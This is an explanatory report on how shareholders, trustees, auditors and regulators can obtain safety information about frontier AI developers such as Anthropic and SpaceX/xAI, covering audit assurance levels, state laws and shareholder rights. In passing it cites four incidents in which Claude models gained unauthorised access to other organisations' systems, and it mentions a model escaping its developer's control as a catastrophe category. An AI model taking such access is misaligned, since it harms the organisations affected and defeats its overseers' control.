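Guardians may make expensive mistakes if they lose nothing by them. The Harvard researchers Fried and Reiter call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories that Israel occupies, and investors and customers who objected began boycotts. Unilever's shares fell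 8% in the first week, and the company lost between $20 billion and $26 billion of market value over the following months, according to Fortune (2026). Many things affect the share price of a company that size, so the dispute probably explains only part of the loss.

Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians also failed to achieve their own aims. In 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave its Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, which they had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses, so the guardians could no longer impose costs on the parent company.

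Anthropic's trustees resemble the Ben & Jerry's board in some ways. They help choose their own successors, shareholders cannot remove them, and they would lose no money if they held back a safe and useful model. Customers would lose the model's benefits, which might have included helping researchers find a treatment for a disease. But the Ben & Jerry's board lost because Unilever had kept enough power to get around it. Someone who fears that investors will rush out a dangerous model could reasonably take the same case as a reason to give such boards more power.

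The structure's designers have replied to such worries, mostly before the 2026 criticism. The trust's lawyers said in 2023 that Anthropic saw it as "a kind of modest experiment", and pointed to the stockholder failsafe. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, assured investors and clients that such a crisis could not happen at Anthropic, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

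These replies show that a trustee cannot interfere directly in the company's work. They are less convincing about the crisis itself, because the trust now elects a board majority, which can normally dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought a similar crisis could happen there. The failsafe has also changed since the lawyers relied on it, and the founders are now the strongest check on the trustees.

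### Founders and employees against the trust

Legal 500 compared seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the first confidential draft left control with the trust and did not include the founders' special share. A later amendment added it. The founders had a practical reason to want the share, since their stock would have given them only a limited say among public shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

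The change weakens one argument for the structure. Anthropic had justified the trust by saying that people without a financial interest should choose most of the board, but the founders each have a stake worth more than $20 billion. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal gain from a fast release, but they also run the company and may care about beating its rivals. Anthropic replies in the prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A supporter could add that the trust elects only four directors and has no vote on shareholder proposals, so without the founders' share, investors could have won the other three seats and passed resolutions demanding faster releases. The share protects Anthropic from that, but it also protects the founders from investors who want more caution.

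Tallarita objects that the trustees could lose a dispute with the founders, for example over whether to hold a very advanced model back for a couple of months of extra tests. He told NPR that the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If the trust ended and its four seats went to a general vote, the founders' share would decide who filled all seven.

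Employees have a lot of money at stake. NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, and non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expects the new wealth to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". The rules for Class E shares reduce this problem because the votes go mostly to employees who have pledged stock to charity and will not keep the proceeds. Employees can still side with the founders for other reasons, such as loyalty or a belief that Anthropic has to stay ahead to make AI safe.

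The requirement for all seven founders to agree is a stronger safeguard. A founder who shared the trustees' concern about a model could refuse to end the trust, and shareholders could not override that refusal. But the trustees may not know whether any founder would refuse. If they expect all seven to agree to end the trust, they might allow a release they object to in order to preserve it, and outsiders would never see a vote.

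## The case for public authorities and independent auditors instead

Shareholders, founders and trustees get their influence over an AI company from its charter and company law. Most of the people its models could harm have no such influence. For example, a hospital that loses patient records in an AI-assisted cyberattack may own no shares in the developer, and its patients cannot elect a trustee. Supporters of the third view therefore want safety information to go to regulators, who answer to the public, or to auditors bound by professional standards.

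An accident that Illinois law treats as a catastrophe could be a minor expense for an AI company's owners. The state's AI safety law, passed in July 2026, covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one incident (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A billion dollars is less than 0.1% of SpaceX's value when it went public.

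This view depends on public authorities being willing to act, but the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. States have gone ahead anyway. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. The Illinois bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

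### A plan for auditing the developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such audits. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

Private firms and non-profits would do most of the auditing, and public authorities would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. The authors doubt that governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with new models, but they also expect purely private auditing to become a formality. Some of them work for organisations that test models or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the demand for audits that they want to create.

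A company's internal audit department would not qualify as an independent auditor. Its staff check the company's controls and are somewhat independent of the teams that build the products. They can be useful to directors because they know the company well and can start work without negotiating access. But they are employees, and Brundage and colleagues consider them too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance on their own.

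The auditors would examine the whole company, since an audit of one model can be accurate but misleading. A developer might have good safeguards on its public chatbot while its staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. It might also protect the chatbot from hackers but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, easier to steal. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards.

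To find safety problems, auditors would need to test versions of a model with the safeguards removed. They would also read incident reports, internal risk assessments and records of release decisions, and interview the staff involved. The developer could protect its secrets by having the auditors work on its premises or on monitored computers, under confidentiality agreements. In return, the developer would promise not to train its models on the auditors' private tests.

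### How much an audit can prove

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. At the highest, the audit should give reliable answers even if the company is trying to cheat.

| Level | Time and access | What it could find | What it could miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of a model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between written policy and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
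| 2 | Months; extensive documents, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full access to every model and authority to examine any area | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
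| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The authors recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 for the companies closest to the state of the art in the near term. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if investment began soon.

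They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. Secrecy and the shortage of auditors are harder problems.

Readers of an audit report need to know its level. In the authors' example of a level 1 conclusion, a three-week test found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An investor could easily take this to mean that the company is safe, but the test covered one system for three weeks and did not cover models the company uses only internally. Even a sound conclusion can go out of date within days or weeks if the company changes the model or its safeguards, so the authors want each report to state its assumptions and to lapse when they no longer hold.

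### Who sees the report and who pays

The board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. Everyone else, including shareholders, however large their stake, would get only a public summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair.

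The auditor's statement matters because the company has a reason to leave out bad news. METR has done something similar for one developer. It read the unredacted version of a safety document and then said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. A shareholder who cannot see the missing passages at least learns what an outsider thought of the redactions.

Charities and the AI companies currently pay for most outside assessments. An auditor that depends on a company for work may go easy on it, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the company might not rehire it after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit and make audit firms disclose their financial ties. They also want firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit for one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's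 fees, but a specialist AI auditor could struggle to stay under that because there are few frontier developers.

Insurers could pay for audits instead, or regulators could pay from a common fund, perhaps raised by a levy on the industry. The paper does not recommend a particular option, because there is little evidence on how well they work. At level 3, though, it would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

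Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. They suggest training academics and letting specialists work under larger accounting or law firms. Rapid growth could produce many poor audits, so they also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American listed companies.

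Stock market listings may make the shortage worse. Auditors might fear that a company would sue them over an honest report that lowered its share price, and they usually have far less money than the companies they examine. One proposal is to give limited legal protection to auditors who follow good practice. If the protection were too broad, people harmed by a model might be unable to hold either the developer or the auditor liable.

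### Illinois and its compulsory audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York, which also regulate these companies, do not require independent audits. According to the law firm Akerman, neither state has a clear way to check that a developer follows its own safety framework.

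The Illinois auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. The auditor's report must explain each failure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

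Under Illinois's rules, shareholders will therefore get a useful yearly document that is based on an outsider's work and that the company must publish. They will also get a report, written by the company itself, before or at each release of a new or substantially modified model. This report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how far outside evaluators were involved.

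Investors will not be able to demand the redacted parts or enforce the act. Only the attorney general can sue, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and LegiScan notes that the act exempts specified information from the state's freedom of information law.

The auditor will also have few fixed safety limits to apply, because the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires a developer's safety framework to include how the developer reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, so an auditor could report that the developer skipped that review.

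Enforcement looks weak for companies of this size, because the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the earlier example, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion in sales by holding a model back for three months. A fine alone would not persuade a company to accept that loss, although a bad report could also drive customers away.

The late start of Illinois's audit requirement leaves time to train auditors. In *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, MultiState estimates this time at roughly a year and a half from the law's passage. The late start also means that, as of December 2026, no American state yet requires a frontier developer to have an independent safety audit.

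### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. The first, SB 813, creates a category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the approval criteria, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An auditor can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Approved auditors must report each year on their methods and on funding changes that affect their independence, but the law does not require them to publish their findings about any company.

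An earlier draft would have gone further by including a state commission to publish both minimum and more demanding standards for AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law gives developers a weaker reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a court can treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

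The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, only registered auditors can sell the kinds of audit the law covers. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with that company for 12 months after the audit. The signed version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could still hope to be hired later.

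Neither law gives shareholders an audit report. Shareholders could use the register to check an auditor's credentials before relying on its work, and an investor requesting an audit could ask the company to choose a state-approved firm.

### The European Commission

The European Commission can do much more than an American state auditor. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe, and fine the developer if it refuses.

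The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. That is more than the company would lose from the three-month delay in the earlier example, so the fine could change its decision if it expected the Commission to find the violation and impose the maximum.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with its AI Act. Signatories must get independent outside evaluations unless they can't find qualified evaluators. That exception could often excuse them from the requirement while the profession is so small. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed the code.

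The Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains. Shareholders have no right to read its evaluation of a model. They would probably first hear of a serious problem when the Commission announced a fine or restriction, after the best time to prevent the harm had passed.

### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

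The accord could give directors an auditor's findings, which they can act on. But it is legally unenforceable, so it gives shareholders no right to the findings and no remedy if a company drops the auditor. A company could also meet its promise with a brief level 1 audit.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff, may learn more. They can notice a problem while staff are still preparing a release, instead of months later in an annual audit. Anthropic has chosen METR for this role, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, as the news agency ANI reported.

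METR can warn Anthropic, but its employee-level access does not let it block a release, and that access depends on the company's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who want access to future models may feel pressure to soften their criticism, even if nobody asks them to. Shareholders have no right to METR's findings and will see whatever METR and Anthropic publish.

### Whether investors need audits of their own

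If good audits already exist, investors have less reason to commission their own. Brundage and colleagues expect investors to be among the main users of audit results, along with customers and insurers. One audit can serve all of them, and a published summary reaches every shareholder at once. If 50 pension funds each sent a team into the same developer, they would use up much of the small supply of auditors, and every extra team would add another way for secrets to leak.

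Investors could make the audits more effective in return. If the shares of a company worth $1.77 trillion fell by 1% after a bad report, its owners would lose $17.7 billion, thousands of times the largest single fine in Illinois. Audits could also help careful developers, which now pay for safety work while careless competitors can make the same claims while spending less.

However, a public audit may not cover what worries an investor. The catastrophes that the Illinois law covers involve weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The sexualised images that Grok generated would not count, so a shareholder who wanted an independent review of that problem would have to get it some other way.

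Shareholders could also ask a company to improve an audit it already has to get, for example with a higher level of assurance, fewer redactions or a wider range of risks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that investors help pay for public studies of how good the auditors are. This would cost a large fund little and would not require access to a developer's secrets.

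## How a shareholder could obtain a safety review

No American law gives a shareholder the right to read an AI company's safety audit or to order a new one. A shareholder who wants either has to use rights that exist for other purposes, such as proposing resolutions or investigating misconduct.

Suppose an investor buys Anthropic shares on 19 November 2026, the first day of trading, and wants independent experts to review whether the company's most capable model could help criminals break into computer systems. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company's Frontier Red Team analyses such abilities before each release. The investor wants outsiders to check that analysis, and wants to read at least a summary of their findings.

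### Who can file a proposal, and when

Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a listed company must include an eligible shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before the annual meeting, and on the card they use to vote. The shareholder therefore does not have to pay to send the proposal to the other shareholders. To be eligible, a shareholder must have continuously held a minimum value of voting stock, which is lower for those who have held it longer.

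| Value held | For at least | Shares needed at $83 each | Earliest filing by someone who bought at Anthropic's listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $25,000 | 1 year | 302 | 19 November 2027 |
| $15,000 | 2 years | 181 | 19 November 2028 |
| $2,000 | 3 years | 25 | 19 November 2029 |

If the share price falls, the investor will need more shares. Small holders cannot combine their shares to meet the thresholds, as JD Supra's *Eligibility for Initial Submissions of Shareholder Proposals* explains, so ten friends with $2,500 each would have to wait three years. Google's non-voting Class N shares do not count. Index funds that bought Anthropic only when it joined their index must count their ownership from that date. Employees and early investors may not be able to count the years they owned shares before the listing, because the rule is based on market value and those shares had no public market.

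The investor must also promise to keep the shares until the meeting and offer to discuss the proposal with the company. The text can be no longer than 500 words.

A proposal normally has to arrive at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. If Anthropic sends out its first proxy statement on 20 April 2027, the deadline for the 2028 meeting will be 22 December 2027, and the investor will have about five weeks to file after qualifying. If Anthropic sends it before 18 March, the deadline will pass before the investor qualifies, and the proposal will have to wait until the 2029 meeting. Investors who bought at the listing cannot use the rule to put a proposal on the 2027 ballot.

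### Writing a proposal that the company cannot leave out

A company can exclude a shareholder proposal on any of 13 grounds, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). The most likely ground for excluding a request for a safety review is "ordinary business", which covers matters so basic to running a company that shareholders cannot sensibly decide them at a meeting. Testing a product before selling it seems to fit that description.

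However, the SEC has long made an exception for important policy issues that go beyond daily management. In January 2024 its staff refused to let Apple omit a proposal from the AFL-CIO asking for a report on its use of AI. The staff adopted stricter guidance in February 2025, and now consider whether an issue is significant to the particular company rather than to society. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that cyber risk is insignificant to the company, since it restricted access to its Mythos model because of that risk.

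Even a proposal on an important issue can fail if it micromanages the company, so the investor should avoid choosing the tests or naming the auditor. Asking for a yearly review is safer than asking for one before each release, which comes close to setting the company's product schedule. The proposal might ask the board to commission an independent review of the cyber risks of the company's most capable models and to publish a summary that leaves out confidential details.

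Anthropic could also seek to exclude the proposal on the ground that it had already done most of what the proposal asked. It could cite METR's access to the company, the external auditor covered by the White House accord and, from 2028, the compulsory audit in Illinois. To counter this, the investor would need to request something those reviews may not provide, such as a published conclusion about cyber risk with a stated level of assurance.

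The investment firm Arjuna Capital and the campaign group Open MIC have already used the rule to ask Alphabet and Meta for reports on the dangers of generative AI in misinformation campaigns, according to Open MIC's *'Existential Risks'*. But they asked the companies to produce the reports themselves, not to let outsiders examine a model.

### Disputes without the SEC's staff

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal would ask the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff said they would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. Both sides generally treated the staff's answer as final and rarely went to court.

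On 17 November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped ruling on whether companies could exclude shareholder proposals, except when a company argued that a proposal was improper under state law. The staff blamed the government shutdown and a backlog of other filings, according to McDermott's *SEC steps back from the shareholder proposal game*. A company could still get a "no objection" letter by stating that it had a basis for exclusion, a process that the law firm A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) compares to a rubber stamp. On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped sending those letters too, as Keel, May and Pustulka report in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*. The staff also stopped ruling on the state-law argument.

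Anthropic would still have to send the SEC its reasons for excluding the cyber proposal at least 80 days before filing its final proxy statement. But if the investor disagreed, only a federal court could settle the dispute. Many individuals with $25,000 in shares could not afford a lawsuit, while a large pension fund could.

Such a fund has some chance of success. Shareholders brought six lawsuits over excluded proposals in the 2026 season. Three settled, one ended in the shareholder's favour, and two have largely favoured the companies, although one of those is still pending. In one of the settled cases, several New York pension funds sued AT&T for excluding a proposal on workforce diversity data on the grounds that it concerned ordinary business. AT&T soon agreed to include it.

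Companies still put most proposals to a vote after the staff's withdrawal. Shareholders voted on 398 of the 627 submitted for 2026, or 63.5%, compared with 60% the year before. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said afterwards that "the world did not end". However, the total number of proposals fell by 19%, and those on social issues fell from 209 to 141. A&O Shearman suggests that shareholders may have held back proposals they expected companies to exclude. If so, the percentage rose partly because the remaining proposals were harder to exclude, and it is weak evidence of how a company would treat a request for a safety review.

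### The plan to abolish the rule

The investor may never be able to use Rule 14a-8, because the SEC proposed to abolish it on 16 September 2026. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the commission's legal authority and that state law and each company's own documents should govern proposals instead. The comment period ended on 20 November. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) says approval is likely because all the commissioners are Republican appointees, although opponents may challenge the rescission in court.

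As of December 2026 the rule is still in force, and A&O Shearman expects it to remain so for the 2027 season. In a separate article, *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the firm expects the SEC to finish some of its main rule changes in early 2027. If the abolition takes effect before 19 November 2027, nobody who bought shares at Anthropic's listing will ever have qualified to use the rule. Long-standing shareholders of Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft can still file for a 2027 meeting if they meet the company's deadline, but those meetings may be the last the rule covers.

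Without the federal shareholder proposal rule, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting if state law and the company's bylaws allowed it. But unless state law or the bylaws also required the company to include the proposal in its own voting materials, the shareholder would have to prepare and send out separate ones, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. This would be expensive at a company as large as Anthropic.

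A second change proposed by the SEC would make the campaign harder to win. Shareholders who cannot attend a meeting return a proxy card, which authorises someone else to vote on their behalf. At present, if a campaigner sends materials to enough shareholders, management cannot use the cards returned to it to vote on a proposal that the cards omit. The change would let management vote these shareholders' shares on the omitted proposal unless they ticked a box forbidding this. Someone who returned Anthropic's card without noticing the box could therefore help defeat the cyber review.

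The SEC (2026) also proposed ending notices of exempt solicitation, which shareholders file to publish their arguments about a vote without collecting proxies themselves. Investors could still write to newspapers or post online, but they would lose a cheap way to publish their arguments alongside the company's own filings.

*SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* (Corso, 2026) reports that commenters warned the SEC to expect more lawsuits if it abolished the rule. Shareholders would also lose a bargaining tool, because a company that receives a proposal often negotiates with the shareholder who filed it to avoid a public vote. The SEC itself complains that the rule gives these shareholders leverage. At Anthropic, where four of the seven founders can defeat any resolution, negotiation may be the most useful result of filing a proposal.

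### Inspecting the board's papers

The investor could make a books-and-records demand without a vote or a year's wait. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law allows a demand from anyone who owns stock, directly or through a broker, with no minimum holding. Google could use it even though it has no vote. (Microsoft's shareholders would use Washington's inspection law because Microsoft is incorporated there.) Section 220 covers only existing documents, so it might let the investor read a past review, but it cannot make Anthropic commission a new one.

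Until 2025, Delaware judges could make a company hand over emails and staff reports when a shareholder's question could not be answered from the board's formal papers. In March 2025 the state limited shareholders' inspection right to a fixed list of documents. The current list, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, includes the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials that directors received "in connection with actions taken" by the board or a committee. An investor would learn little about a model from most of the other items, such as the bylaws and three years of financial statements.

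The investor must also have a "proper purpose", which the statute defines as one reasonably related to a stockholder's interest as a stockholder. Curiosity about AI safety would not be enough, and a wish to protect the public probably wouldn't be either. In 1971 Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled against a man who had bought shares in Honeywell, a Delaware company, to try to stop it making fragmentation bombs. The court found that he was pursuing his political views rather than an economic interest in the company. Delaware judges are not bound by that decision, but an investor would be wise to explain how a cyber incident could reduce the value of the shares.

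Investigating possible mismanagement is a proper purpose if the shareholder can show a credible basis for suspecting it, even without proof of wrongdoing. Here the investor could cite the four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic could reply that it had investigated and disclosed the incidents, and that mistakes by staff do not show mismanagement by the board.

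Whether the investor could then read a particular document would depend largely on who had received it.

| Document | Could the investor see it? |
| --- | --- |
| Minutes of a board or committee discussion of the model's cyber risk | Yes, the parts related to the purpose |
| A risk report that the board voted to approve | Yes, the parts related to the purpose |
| Slides that a board committee received without deciding anything | Uncertain, because the statute covers materials connected with an action |
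| An evaluation that only executives saw | Only under a narrow exception |
| Raw test logs | Only under the same exception |

Goodwin (2025), a law firm, describes two exceptions to the fixed list. If a company lacks certain listed records, a court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". This might help if Anthropic's directors had discussed a model without taking minutes, but a technical evaluation is not usually a substitute for minutes. A court can also order the company to produce other records if the shareholder has a compelling need for them and they are necessary and essential to the shareholder's purpose. The statute requires clear and convincing evidence that they are essential, which is difficult for a shareholder to provide without having read them.

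A shareholder therefore probably cannot obtain a model evaluation that nobody showed to the board. At Anthropic this could include many evaluations. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, according to Sharma. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the company's Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other companies' systems already create. That vote would bring the report within section 220. When the two executives decide alone, the board's papers may contain nothing about the evaluation.

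These rules give a company that fears inspection a reason to keep detailed results away from its directors. But directors can also be sued for knowing nothing about a central risk. After a deadly listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead in 2019, partly because the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. So the investor could learn something from Anthropic's minutes even if they barely mentioned cyber risk.

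If Anthropic refused the demand or did not reply within five business days, the investor could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order the inspection. Even if the investor won, the company could black out unrelated passages and require the investor to keep the rest confidential. The investor might then be unable to warn other shareholders.

### What a public benefit corporation has to report

The Delaware Code requires public benefit corporations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to give their stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well they are serving the public. According to a Unit of Impact help page, the statement must contain the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. Stockholders get it without making a demand, but the company does not have to publish it.

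The statement probably would not satisfy the investor, because the board chooses its own standards and the company can write the whole document without an outside reviewer. Anthropic could say it had tested every model for cyber risk and leave out all the results.

A PBC's charter or bylaws can require it to issue its statement more often, publish it, use a third-party standard or obtain periodic certification from a third party, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 366*. The standard or certification must concern the company's stated public benefit or the interests of the people the company affects. A review of whether Anthropic's models help hackers would easily fit the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

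The explicit permission is valuable because shareholders' power to write bylaws is limited. In 2008 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a bylaw could not force directors to spend the company's money when their fiduciary duties required them to refuse. A bylaw ordering an audit at an ordinary company such as Meta might fail for the same reason. At Anthropic, the investor could point to a statute that expressly allows a bylaw to require outside certification.

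Three groups could bring about the change at Anthropic, assuming its charter sets no unusual voting requirements:

- The directors could adopt a bylaw themselves if the charter gives them that power, as most Delaware charters do. Four of the seven would be enough, so the trust's directors could do it if they all agreed.
- Shareholders could adopt a bylaw by a majority vote. Any four founders could pass it or block it.
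- The directors and shareholders together could amend the charter. The board would have to propose the amendment first, and holders of a majority of the voting stock would then have to approve it.

A charter amendment would be harder to undo than a bylaw because removing it would need both approvals again. But the public shareholders could not secure any of these changes without the support of the founders or the directors.

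The choice of standard would also matter. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Such a certificate shows that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, but not how well a particular model can attack a bank's computers. To find that out, auditors would have to test the models. The bylaw would have to require those tests and set their frequency, because a model can change several times between yearly certificates.

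### Rights that investors negotiate

A private investor can avoid many of these difficulties by negotiating a right to safety information before buying shares. The contract could, for example, require the company to deliver each independent cyber review within 30 days, or to commission one if none existed. The investor would not need to prove a proper purpose or persuade the founders to vote for disclosure, and could sue if the company did not comply.

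Such rights usually end at the IPO, partly because federal rules restrict a listed company from giving important information to only some shareholders. OpenAI is still private, so its investors could make their next investment conditional on OpenAI publishing a safety report and promising to continue doing so after it lists. Public shareholders would then benefit too, though they might have no right to enforce the promise.

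Section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation law also allows companies to make governance agreements with their stockholders. A listed company could use one to promise a large investor that it would commission an independent review. These agreements are among the documents that shareholders can inspect under section 220, so an ordinary shareholder with a proper purpose could at least find out what the company had promised.

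Some investors are also customers, and may obtain more information by asking as customers. Sharma advises companies that buy AI services to negotiate notice of material changes to promised safeguards and, where possible, the right to end the contract. A bank that uses Claude could likewise ask for evidence about cyber risks to its own systems. Anthropic might well agree to keep the bank's business, whereas one small shareholder's vote would give it little reason to.

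### SpaceX and Texas law

A shareholder who wanted a similar review of xAI's Grok models would have to ask SpaceX, which owns xAI. Section 220 does not apply to SpaceX because it is a Texas company, and SpaceX is not a public benefit corporation. Texas has its own inspection right for shareholders who have held their shares for at least six months or own at least 5% of the company. Someone who bought shares on 12 June, SpaceX's first day of trading, qualifies from 12 December 2026.

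The shareholder can ask for books, financial records and minutes that relate to a proper purpose. Since May 2025, Texas has excluded emails, text messages and similar communications unless they carry out a corporate action. It also lets a listed company refuse a demand connected with certain lawsuits against it. The Texas statute has no equivalent of Delaware's detailed list, so a shareholder could argue that "books" include a formal safety evaluation. SpaceX could reply that the word covers only corporate and financial records, and the shareholder might have to go to court to settle the question.

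The federal proposal rule applies to SpaceX as it does to Anthropic, so an investor who bought at SpaceX's listing and held $25,000 in voting shares could file a proposal from 12 June 2027 if the rule still existed. But since September 2025, Texas has allowed listed companies based in the state to adopt a stricter rule. Under such a rule, a shareholder must hold $1 million in voting shares, or 3% of the company's voting shares, from at least six months before the meeting until it ends, and must seek support from holders of at least 67% of the voting power.

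At a company with many small shareholders, the last requirement could mean writing to thousands of people. If the requirement is read literally, a SpaceX shareholder might meet it by writing only to Elon Musk, who has about 82% of the votes and could defeat the proposal alone.

If SpaceX adopted the Texas rule, it could argue that a smaller holder's proposal was improper under state law, which is a federal ground for excluding it. The shareholder could answer that the SEC's lower thresholds decide who is eligible. If the SEC abolishes its rule, shareholders could no longer make that argument, and one with $25,000 in stock would need another $975,000 in stock to file.

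## Who sees safety audits in other industries

Outsiders regularly inspect company accounts, nuclear plants, banks, mining dams and large construction projects. These inspectors seldom work for shareholders, though supporters of AI audits often treat the inspections as precedents. What shareholders learn ranges from a published opinion in accounting to almost nothing in banking.

### Company accounts

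The yearly audit of a listed company's accounts is the closest precedent for what AI investors might request, because the auditor addresses the report to the shareholders as well as the board. Federal law requires the audit, and the company publishes the report. The auditor can ask for any record that bears on the accounts, such as a contract or a bank statement, and can question the staff. If managers refuse, the auditor can decline to give an opinion, and the SEC does not accept the company's annual accounts without one.

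Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a committee of independent directors, rather than shareholders, hires, pays and supervises the auditor. Most companies ask shareholders to approve the choice of firm at the annual meeting, usually in an advisory vote. The auditor tells the committee about disagreements with managers but keeps the detailed working papers.

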